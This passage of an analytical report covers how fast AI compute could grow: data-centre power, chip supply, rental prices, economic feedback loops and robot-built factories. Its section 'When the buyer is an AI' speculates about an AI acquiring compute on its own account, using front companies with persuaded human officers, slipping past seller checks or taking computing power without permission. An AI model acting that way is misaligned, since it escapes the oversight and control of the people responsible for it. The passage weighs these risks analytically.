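The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends heavily on their size. New Carlisle had about 500,000 of Amazon's smaller Trainium2 chips running on 398 megawatts of IT power, or 0.8 kilowatts each. Computing power is a better comparison. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s per gigawatt of IT power in June 2026, New Carlisle about 0.8 million in October, and Colossus 1 about 0.7 million when it opened with actual H100s. So a company that replaced H100s with GB300s could get over 60% more computing power from the same electricity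 supply. The old building would need new cooling and stronger floors, but for a company short of power this is one of the quicker ways to add computing capacity.

### Building ten times as much

xAI's method depends on things that are scarce. Few cities have a huge empty building beside a disused power plant with its transmission lines intact. Mobile turbines are also limited. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, the rental company Solaris owned 600 megawatts of turbines in 2025 and xAI was using about 400 of them. xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of the 1,700 that Solaris had on order or already in its fleet. Ten times as much would be 11.4 gigawatts, nearly seven times the supplier's whole order book and about as much as GE Vernova ships in a year at its recent rate.

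Other developers turned to whatever generating equipment was available. Crusoe, the company building Abilene, bought 29 aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines. The builders of another OpenAI site in Texas ordered more than 670 piston engines to produce 2.58 gigawatts. At that rate, a ten-gigawatt site would need about 2,600 engines, excluding spares. A site in New Mexico plans to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Each of these markets had been small, so waiting times for aeroderivative turbines soon grew too.

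A data centre that makes all its own electricity needs spare generators, because it has no grid to cover for one that breaks. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, or 13 to 17 gigawatts for a ten-gigawatt site. Developers worldwide have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but *The IEA Weighs in* puts the amount under construction at only 5.6 gigawatts. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power to be running by 2030.

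Building faster also costs more. An empty data centre with a grid connection typically costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview, while Crusoe's chief executive put the figure at $19.2 billion for one with its own gas plant. The premium is still modest compared with the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI puts the total cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of IT power, most of it for chips and servers that lose value every month they stand idle.

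The power of the world's largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site ten times the size of Colossus 2 would appear in about 33 months, in August 2029. But the largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would predict over four. A new, bigger project could still overtake it, since Colossus 2 took only 15 months, but the developer would need to have found the electricity already.

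### Chips without power, and power without chips

In 2026 some companies had chips they couldn't use, and many more couldn't get the chips they wanted. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment. Colossus 1 was affected for longer in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it could run only about three quarters of its computing power until November, while xAI was removing one set of cooling machines and the third substation wasn't yet connected. A Microsoft building in San Antonio was finished before its substation and probably stood unused until July 2024, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026).

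Across the industry, chips were probably at least as scarce as electricity in 2026, though the balance differed from company to company. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and TSMC's packaging lines couldn't keep up with orders. TSMC's customers also paid extra for hot lots, which are rushed through production, and they are unlikely to have done so if they had nowhere to plug the chips in.

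Easing only one of the two shortages would also expose the other. If the supply of chips tripled, many of them would have to wait for power, and if the power supply tripled instead, buildings would stand empty for lack of chips. For this reason, the IEA has barely changed its 2030 forecast for data centre electricity use since 2025, despite much higher investment. It expects all data centres together to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with the AI-focused ones tripling their use.

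### Opposition on the ground, and data centres in orbit

People who live near data centres object to noise, air pollution, water use and the risk of higher electricity bills. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon project because of "unanswered questions". Lordstown, also in Ohio, has banned future data centres, and OpenAI faces opposition to its site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

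Companies that generate their own power give opponents more official decisions to challenge. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied OpenAI's site on the Mexican border, and environmental groups are also trying to slow the federal permit process. Cleanview thinks this could delay the project by years. In New Jersey, a data centre for Microsoft is supposed to run on 400 megawatts of engines. Its developer has repeatedly failed to get a permit for minor sources of pollution, and applying for a major-source permit would take years.

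Local opposition doesn't always slow a company down, because the company can build elsewhere. When residents and officials in Memphis objected to more gas turbines, xAI put them in Mississippi, six miles from the data centre. Environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over the company's unpermitted turbines, but Colossus 2 still reached a gigawatt faster than any other site. Moving gets harder as projects grow, because a ten-gigawatt site would need a pipeline or power lines that cross many towns, each with its own objections.

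Some companies hope to avoid neighbours and power grids by putting data centres in orbit. SpaceX unveiled a satellite for this in June 2026, according to Duprey (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’*. It spans 70 metres and provides up to 150 kilowatts of computing power, enough for about 65 of the accelerators in Memphis, so a gigawatt would take nearly 6,700 satellites. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the chips can cool only by radiation. A panel at 57°C radiates roughly 0.6 kilowatts per square metre from each side, so each satellite would need at least 125 square metres of two-sided panel, and more when sunlight warms it. Orbital data centres would avoid land permits and the wait for turbines, but SpaceX would have to build and launch thousands of satellites, and the chips would come from the same busy fabs that supply data centres on the ground.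 As of late 2026, orbital data centres are still a plan, with some serious engineering behind it, and they add no noticeable amount to the world's compute.

### What better planning could shorten

AI is well suited to the paperwork and calculation that come before construction. Before a utility connects a large customer, its engineers simulate how the new load would affect the network, and they often have to repeat these studies when other projects drop out of the queue. A capable AI could run the studies in hours, spot connection requests for projects that are unlikely to be built, and prepare permit applications with fewer mistakes. Officials would still have to hold hearings, and courts to hear appeals.

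The larger gain may come from using existing power lines better. Grids have spare capacity most of the time because utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. Epoch AI reports that data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. The 99 sites it covers can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, so four to eight gigawatts are typically unused. The IEA recommends flexible connections, in which a data centre gets power sooner if it agrees to use less when the grid is under strain. AI companies could then pause training or switch to batteries, and software could control the timing. This requires no new power lines, so it could save years where the grid falls short for only a few hours a year, but it does little where local lines are full all day.

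Utilities aren't ready to take full advantage of AI. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle to using it. Open-data policies cover only a tenth of the world's electricity consumption, and an AI can't find spare capacity in a network if the owner doesn't measure it or won't share the measurements.

Construction would also gain from better schedules. At Abilene, an AI that foresaw the problems with later buildings might have saved a few months. But in the formula above, if power takes three years because a transformer takes that long, planning helps only if developers order the transformer earlier or do without it. They could order standard transformers and turbines before choosing a site, and an AI that forecast demand well would make that less risky. The AI couldn't help much with a surge in demand that nobody had planned for, because the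 factories would already have sold their output for years ahead.

Epoch AI's 2025 essay estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. It said that robots and AI-optimised designs might shorten this, perhaps to as little as four months, but still predicted a slowdown. Experience in 2026 partly supports this view. Builders have become remarkably quick at putting up the data centre itself, but the queues for turbines and grid connections, over which AI has the least direct control, have grown to several years.

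## What more money can buy, and how fast

A company that can't wait for new fabs and power lines can pay for accelerators that already exist. Renting chips that are already running, or moving a laboratory's own chips from customers to research, can bring results within weeks. Outbidding rivals for chips about to leave the packaging plant takes months, and financing new factories takes years. AI companies tried most of these options in 2026, which provides some evidence of what money can and can't speed up.

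### How much compute already exists

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This unit, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Because new chips take time to install, only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

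In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this stock had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That average includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. At the nine-month rate, the stock would have reached 45–50 million equivalents by early December 2026.

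Most of the individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total includes chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on, as well as old chips that are no longer in use.

### Taking chips from other users

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had taken over all 16 million that were running, its compute would have grown about ninefold. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute again in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, its share of the total rose from 11% to about 17%, and taking over the rest would now multiply its compute by only about six. Acquiring all the installed chips can therefore give a leading company a one-time increase of less than tenfold.

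The quickest part of that jump comes from reassigning existing compute to research. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so it could have doubled its research compute by cutting off its customers. Anthropic would have gained less, because it already spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Google could have gained more. It had about four million equivalents running, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of them. The rest went to cloud customers and to products such as recommendation systems. Giving everything to DeepMind would have multiplied DeepMind's compute by 2.5, but Google would have had to break contracts and make its products worse.

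A lab can't always redirect the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may have no operational control over those machines. Counting those machines changes a lab's total by 10–25%, depending on the lab. More importantly, customers pay for the next round of chips. A lab might stop serving them for a month if it thought it was close to a breakthrough, but the longer it did so, the less it could buy afterwards.

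Companies can also rent compute on a very large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and Anthropic didn't have to build anything to get it. But the price may have been high, since $15 billion is more than twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

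Such deals need an owner willing to give up the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of what they rent out is under multi-year contracts. To buy out a contract, a new tenant has to offer the current tenant more than the chips are worth to that tenant, which could be a lot if it is a rival lab. Buying a whole cloud company doesn't solve this, because the buyer also takes on the company's obligations to its customers. Competition authorities may also take months to approve the purchase.

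Ending the uses that society could most easily give up wouldn't free many chips. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all the world's text-to-video services, training included, needed about 73,000 GPUs in 2026. The paper calls its figures a lower bound, but even ten times as many GPUs would be under 2% of the stock. Recommendation systems use far more. By outside estimates, they took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025, but they also select the advertisements that bring in Meta's money.

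Compute collected in this way would also be scattered over many data centres. That hardly matters for running copies of an AI researcher or thousands of small experiments, but a single large training run is harder to spread out because its chips constantly exchange data.

### Winning a larger share of new chips

If the world's stock of accelerators doubles every D months, one month's output increases it by a fraction 2^(1/D) − 1. A buyer who took every new accelerator in the world for a month would therefore gain 10.4% of the existing stock at the older seven-month doubling time, or 8% at the nine-month one. In late 2026, 8% of the stock is nearly four million H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI was using a year earlier.

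No company gets all the output, so suppose a firm starts with a share a of the stock and wins a share w of each month's new chips. To double its compute it needs new chips equal to a times today's stock. The world therefore has to produce a / w times today's stock, which takes

t = D × log₂(1 + a / w)

To double its own stock, a firm with 10% of the world's stock that wins 20% of output has to wait until the world's stock has grown by half. The table gives the results for a firm that starts with 10%. The last two columns assume that the world's stock doubles every nine months.

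| Share of new chips won | Months to double, at the 7-month rate | Months to double, at the 9-month rate | Compute after one year | Compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.5× | 16× |
| 20% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4× | 31× |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 9× | 76× |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16× | 151× |

A firm that buys 10% of the world's chip output only keeps pace with everyone else. Buying 20% gives the fourfold yearly growth that OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025, so a buyer would need roughly half of the output to grow much faster than the leading labs already do.

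Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At that price, a month of the world's AI chip output would cost nearly $120 billion. That is reasonably close to the total investment in AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about $83 billion a month. A few companies and governments could raise that much for a month or two if prices stayed the same.

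They would then need somewhere to put the chips. At the density of Colossus 2, one month's output needs about three gigawatts of IT power, two and a half times what that site had in November 2026. Even with space ready, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months in early 2025 to go from delivery to serving paying customers, though it later cut that to weeks.

Measuring new chips by computing power alone understates how much they add to the capacity for running AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent's speed also depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. At the faster rate, a month's output of chips adds about 14% to the capacity for running agents. A company that mainly wants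 more AI researchers therefore gets more from new chips than from older ones rated at the same number of H100-equivalents.

The three-year column also depends on how much other buyers spend. Performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. If the computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year, spending has to grow about 1.7 times a year (2.5 / 1.49). At that rate, annual spending of $1 trillion would reach nearly $5 trillion after three years, more than 4% of today's gross world product.

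### What is left to divert

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. Taking wafers from phones and computers could have given these companies enough dies for eight times as many accelerators, but each accelerator also needed memory and packaging. Buying all the remaining memory and packaging would have increased output by at most 11%.

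Epoch AI describes packaging as the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity during 2025, from under 40,000 wafers a month to about 70,000. The shortage eased, but customers were short of packaging again by mid-2026. Nvidia had reserved much of the supply in advance, and The Machine Behind AI cites one report that it had reserved over 60% for 2025 and 2026. A rich latecomer therefore can't simply outbid Nvidia for packaging, and has to buy Nvidia's chips or persuade someone to give up a reservation.

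Memory was harder to expand. The American memory maker Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of his 25 years in the industry. HBM prices jumped early in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

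Memory makers can shift production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. This is the largest remaining way to divert existing capacity to AI, but each wafer still takes months to become finished HBM. AI demand raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

Memory makes up far more of a chip's cost than the gallium that Akimitsu discusses, so its price matters much more. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. At the late-2025 share, a doubling of HBM prices would raise their component costs by 63%. Nvidia could absorb some of the increase because it sells its accelerators for far more than the parts cost, but the extra money would go to memory makers without producing any more chips that month.

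### When spending raises prices

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, and capacity that customers could rent without a contract sold out. The rise was unusual for a chip that had been on sale since 2022, because accelerators normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones offer more work per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rush to demand for Anthropic's coding tools and for open models, and to AI start-ups that had just raised money.

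Prices kept rising into the autumn. IntuitionLabs checked the companies' price lists and found that Amazon's price for an H100 reserved in advance rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of the newest chips without a contract was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 for the same group two years earlier, though the mix of chips and sellers in that group has changed.

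Sellers have also been able to demand longer commitments. CoreWeave reportedly raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three (*AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a news summary by gmays). At $2.35 an hour, a three-year contract costs about $62,000 per H100, even if the customer only needs the chip for the first month.

Over a month, the supply of chips is nearly fixed. If every company doubled its spending, prices would double and nobody would get more compute. But if one company that accounts for 10% of all spending doubled its budget while the others kept theirs, total spending and prices would both rise by 10%, and the company's share would go from 10% to about 18%. It would get 82% more compute, all of it taken from other buyers, who might raise their own bids in response.

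Over longer periods, higher prices do bring out more chips. Economists measure this by the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of ε, output grows in proportion to

spending^(ε / (1 + ε))

If the price elasticity of supply, ε, is 0.5, doubling all spending raises output by 26% and prices by 59%. If ε is 2, output rises by 59% and prices by 26%. Nobody has a good estimate of ε for accelerators. Over a month, ε must be close to zero, since the wafers for that month's chips entered the fab half a year earlier. It should be much higher over three years.

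### Paying for new capacity

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times describes how the wait grows with the size of a lab's investment. The costs in the table are the scale of compute investment at which a lab runs into each constraint, not the price of the building itself.

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented accelerators | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Accelerators of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
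| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some of these waits have turned out shorter. Anthropic's deal for Colossus shows that companies can rent compute at hundreds of times the scale Epoch AI had in mind, at least when an owner is willing to rent out a whole data centre. TSMC has also announced fabs on existing Taiwanese sites less than two years before production. Epoch AI expected the delays to keep OpenAI from having a trillion-dollar stock of compute until about 2035, rather than about 2030. It assumed spending had been growing 2.2 times a year, but OpenAI's spending was on course to triple in 2026, to $50 billion.

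Money helps most by removing suppliers' reasons to delay expansion. A buyer who pays in advance for several years of output takes on the risk that the chipmaker's fab will sit idle. The buyer could do the same for ASML and its mirror supplier, so that all three expand at once. That might save a year or more, but the machines would still take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

It would also take an unusual investor, because most prefer to spend in stages and check the returns before continuing, even though each check adds delay. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

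A lab that starts with a tenth of the world's stock and has a nearly unlimited budget might therefore double or triple its research compute in a month, mostly by diverting chips that serve its customers and making a large rental deal. In a year, its total compute might reach four to nine times the starting level if it won between a fifth and a half of new output and had the power ready. Over three years, the same shares would bring the total to 31 to 76 times the starting level. Fabs that the lab had paid for would begin to add noticeably to the total only then.

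### Revenue that buys more compute

A lab that improves its AI can charge for it and spend the income on more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop in a model of AI progress. The model gives each link in a loop an elasticity and multiplies the elasticities to get the loop's strength. For example, 1% better AI might earn a lab 2% more revenue, which it spends on 2% more training compute. If each 1% more compute makes the next AI 0.3% better, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Because this is below 1, the loop would amplify other progress but fade out by itself.

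Progress accelerates without outside help when three loops together exceed one:

br / (1 − d) + yk + bye / (1 − d) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity affects another. The effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability is b, and the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress is r. The effect of past algorithmic progress on the rate of further progress is d, which must be below one for the formula to hold. The effect of capability on revenue is y. The effect of training compute and data on capability is k, and the effect of compute for experiments and for running AI researchers on the rate of algorithmic progress is e. The first term represents the software loop, and the other two represent loops that involve earning and spending money.

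The model assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more compute. That is reasonable for a small firm, which can spend more without affecting prices. For the whole industry, slow supply weakens both money terms by the factor ε / (1 + ε) from the previous calculation. Suppose the three terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, where the last two are the money terms. They add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. If ε is 0.5, the money terms shrink to a third of their size and the total falls to 0.7, so progress no longer accelerates. These numbers are invented, but they show how a chip shortage could break a feedback loop that looks self-sustaining to a single company.

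Anthropic is the best real example of the loop. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Rents were climbing during these months, so some of the increase went to higher prices, but Anthropic undoubtedly got a lot more compute as well.

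It could do so because others used most of the compute on the market, and it was taking a growing share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of running compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the industry, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is feasible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the software loop.

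### When the buyer is an AI

Today AI mostly advises on these purchases. A lab's own model could forecast how much compute the lab will need, search for idle capacity and compare hundreds of contracts. The lab already has money, lawyers and a credit record, so it could act on good advice at once. The advice might save weeks of negotiation, and an accurate forecast would be worth more, because the lab could reserve memory and packaging before its rivals did. But the lab's budget would still limit what it could buy, and its directors may not be willing to bet $100 billion on a forecast they can't check.

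An agent that spends on its owner's behalf can get compute faster, but on a smaller scale. In 2025 cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of accelerators with a few days' notice or less. At $2.35 an hour each, a thousand H100s cost about $1.7 million a month. An agent with a funded account could order them in minutes if any were free, but they would be only about 0.002% of the world's stock. Sellers will want to talk to the owner before accepting a much larger order.

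A system acting on its own account would first need an income. If one copy needed eight H100s, it would have to earn about $19 an hour to rent them, and it could spend anything above that on running more copies. A very capable AI could surely find work at that rate, so it is easy to imagine the economic loop working on a small scale. Its growth would depend on how much work the AI could find and whether anyone would sell it compute in bulk.

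The law makes it difficult for an AI to buy in bulk. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't own servers or sign a contract in its own name. It could pay some small providers in cryptocurrency, but a large contract would require a company with human officers, who would be legally responsible and could change their minds. An AI that was good at persuading people, or at making them rich, might find such officers without much trouble.

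Sellers also check their customers. Before reserving thousands of accelerators for three years, a cloud company wants evidence that the customer can pay for the full term, and TSMC inspects its customers' data centres. These checks protect the seller's money and weren't designed to detect an AI, so a front company with real funds and a real building might pass them. Passing would get harder as its orders grew, because sellers know all of the few buyers of that size. An AI might also take computing power without permission, but it would be limited to machines that already exist, and heavy use is difficult to hide for long.

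Export controls can block a purchase even when the buyer has the money. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. The United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines, and of components such as HBM. Sellers therefore have to know where their chips are going, which makes it harder for buyers to stay anonymous.

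Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's share is small even though it has plenty of money and strong reasons to want more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's, and it took several years and a large network of willing people.

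## Robots, self-building factories and chip supply without people

Many delays in chip supply exist because people run the industry. Construction crews go home at night, and engineers need years of training. If AI and robots did all the physical work, factories could produce their own workforce, so output could grow without waiting for people. This would greatly shorten some delays, but others, such as the time a wafer spends in a furnace, have little to do with labour.

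### Twice as many robots

In the chip-production loop, doubling the number of robots, factories and mines doubles the number of robots that can be built in the same time. Building more copies of a factory doesn't get harder the way research tends to as the easy ideas run out. If robots also get a little better, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought therefore puts the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at about 80%, higher than for software or chip technology. In making this estimate, Forethought sets aside regulation and war and assumes that innovation will keep making up for scarcer raw materials, as it has in the past.

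In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) extended the argument from chips to the whole physical economy. They expect an industrial explosion to start later and more slowly than an intelligence explosion, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, while millions of robots take years to build. In their account, AIs first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually machines build things at the scale of atoms.

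In the first stage, AI would watch workers through phones or other sensors and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run firms would triple output, and former office workers taking physical jobs would double the workforce. The factor of three for firms looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, studied the same gap between top and average plants in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He found that top plants in a typical industry get about 50% more from their inputs, and that only about a third of the difference comes from things an AI could fix, such as management. Fixing those would add 10% to 20% to output, far less than the 200% increase that tripling implies.

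Davidson and Hadshar estimated how long the stock of robots and factories would take to double in the robot stage. They first estimated how long existing factories would take to produce new equipment worth as much as the factories themselves. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years. Good management by AI might make production two to four times faster.

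They then estimated how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure and adds that robots could multiply even faster at first, because outside investors would pay for more of them.

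But the $100,000 price assumes that the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, each robot's price must cover about ten times as much of that cost. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthened their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, then shortened it to about a year because AI would also do the engineering and management now included in the price. At one point they conclude instead that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years", so the one-year figure is very rough.

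In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder made a more detailed estimate using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work, nobody invented anything new, and all output went into building more capacity. With delays and rising mining costs included, the economy would double in between nine months and 1.2 years. If half the output went to people instead, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

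The estimates agree on a doubling time of roughly a year, but they aren't independent, because Binder's estimate and one of Davidson and Hadshar's methods use the same government's data on the same factories. They also describe an economy that is already full of robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. Electricity would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

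A reader who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since Binder assumes that AI can do all human work.

### The slowest input sets the pace

An economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential part can copy itself. Binder measures this speed by payback time, the time a sector needs to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers use. The table gives payback times from *The AI Industrial Explosion* for four sectors of a solar-powered robot economy. The shortest possible doubling time is the payback time multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because new equipment starts producing before the old equipment has finished copying itself.

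| Sector | Payback time | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 19 days | 13 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 7 days |

This economy can't double in less than 13 months, because everything in it needs electricity. That limit would stay the same if robots made machine tools ten times faster, but would fall to six and a half months if engineers halved the payback time of solar power. Binder calculates a doubling time of 17 months for all the sectors together.

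The ten-day figure for computing is weak evidence of how fast the supply of advanced chips could grow. The tables cover American industry in 2017 as if it were a closed economy, although the United States doesn't make EUV machines. They also average over whole industries, so they don't show a bottleneck at a single company such as ASML. Binder himself thinks chips and robots could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

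Delays slow growth in another way. Suppose equipment produces k times its own value in new equipment each year, but the new equipment takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ)

and the doubling time is 0.69 / g. The table compares equipment that produces its own value in six months (k = 2) with equipment that is ten times as productive (k = 20).

| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time, k = 2 | Doubling time, k = 20 |
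|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months | 13 days |
| One year | 9.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Two years | 13.8 months | 6.2 months |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only 2.6 times as fast if there is a one-year delay. In a robot-run chip industry, the delay τ therefore matters more as the robots improve.

### What robots could do in late 2026

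Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). Most couldn't do much useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research and marketing. Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over 38,000 in the year to that point, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

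Robots' skills are improving quickly from a low level. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials of folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms in 30 homes that were new to them. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Humanoids also work in car plants, but people are still faster, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In Chinese garment factories, robots still find it hard to separate two pieces of fabric, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little doesn't lift it, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

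Chipmaking requires much higher reliability. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step repair without a mistake only about 60% of the time, and a mistake inside a lithography machine can stop it for days.

If robots became good enough, the world could make a lot of them fairly soon. Denain and Rivière found that the tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. Current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer output could grow much faster than chip output, because reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a clean room. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable,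 and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, so production could be higher if robots helped to build robots.

Each robot would also need computing power. Binder uses an estimate that human-level performance takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly half an H100, although plausible values span four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, ten million robots would use five million H100s, or about a tenth of the installed stock in late 2026. This would leave fewer chips for AI research until the robots had added to the supply.

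### The people in the supply chain

A modern fab is already one of the most automated kinds of factory. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers, software routes them, and people mainly look after the machines. Samsung set up a team in 2026 to bring robots into its fabs, and its first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers (Sherri Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on how mobile robots should recharge (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, was due to begin field tests at a chip plant (The Korea Daily, 2026, *Boston Dynamics Atlas*). These companies want fabs that run without people, but in late 2026 they were still working on chargers and first trials.

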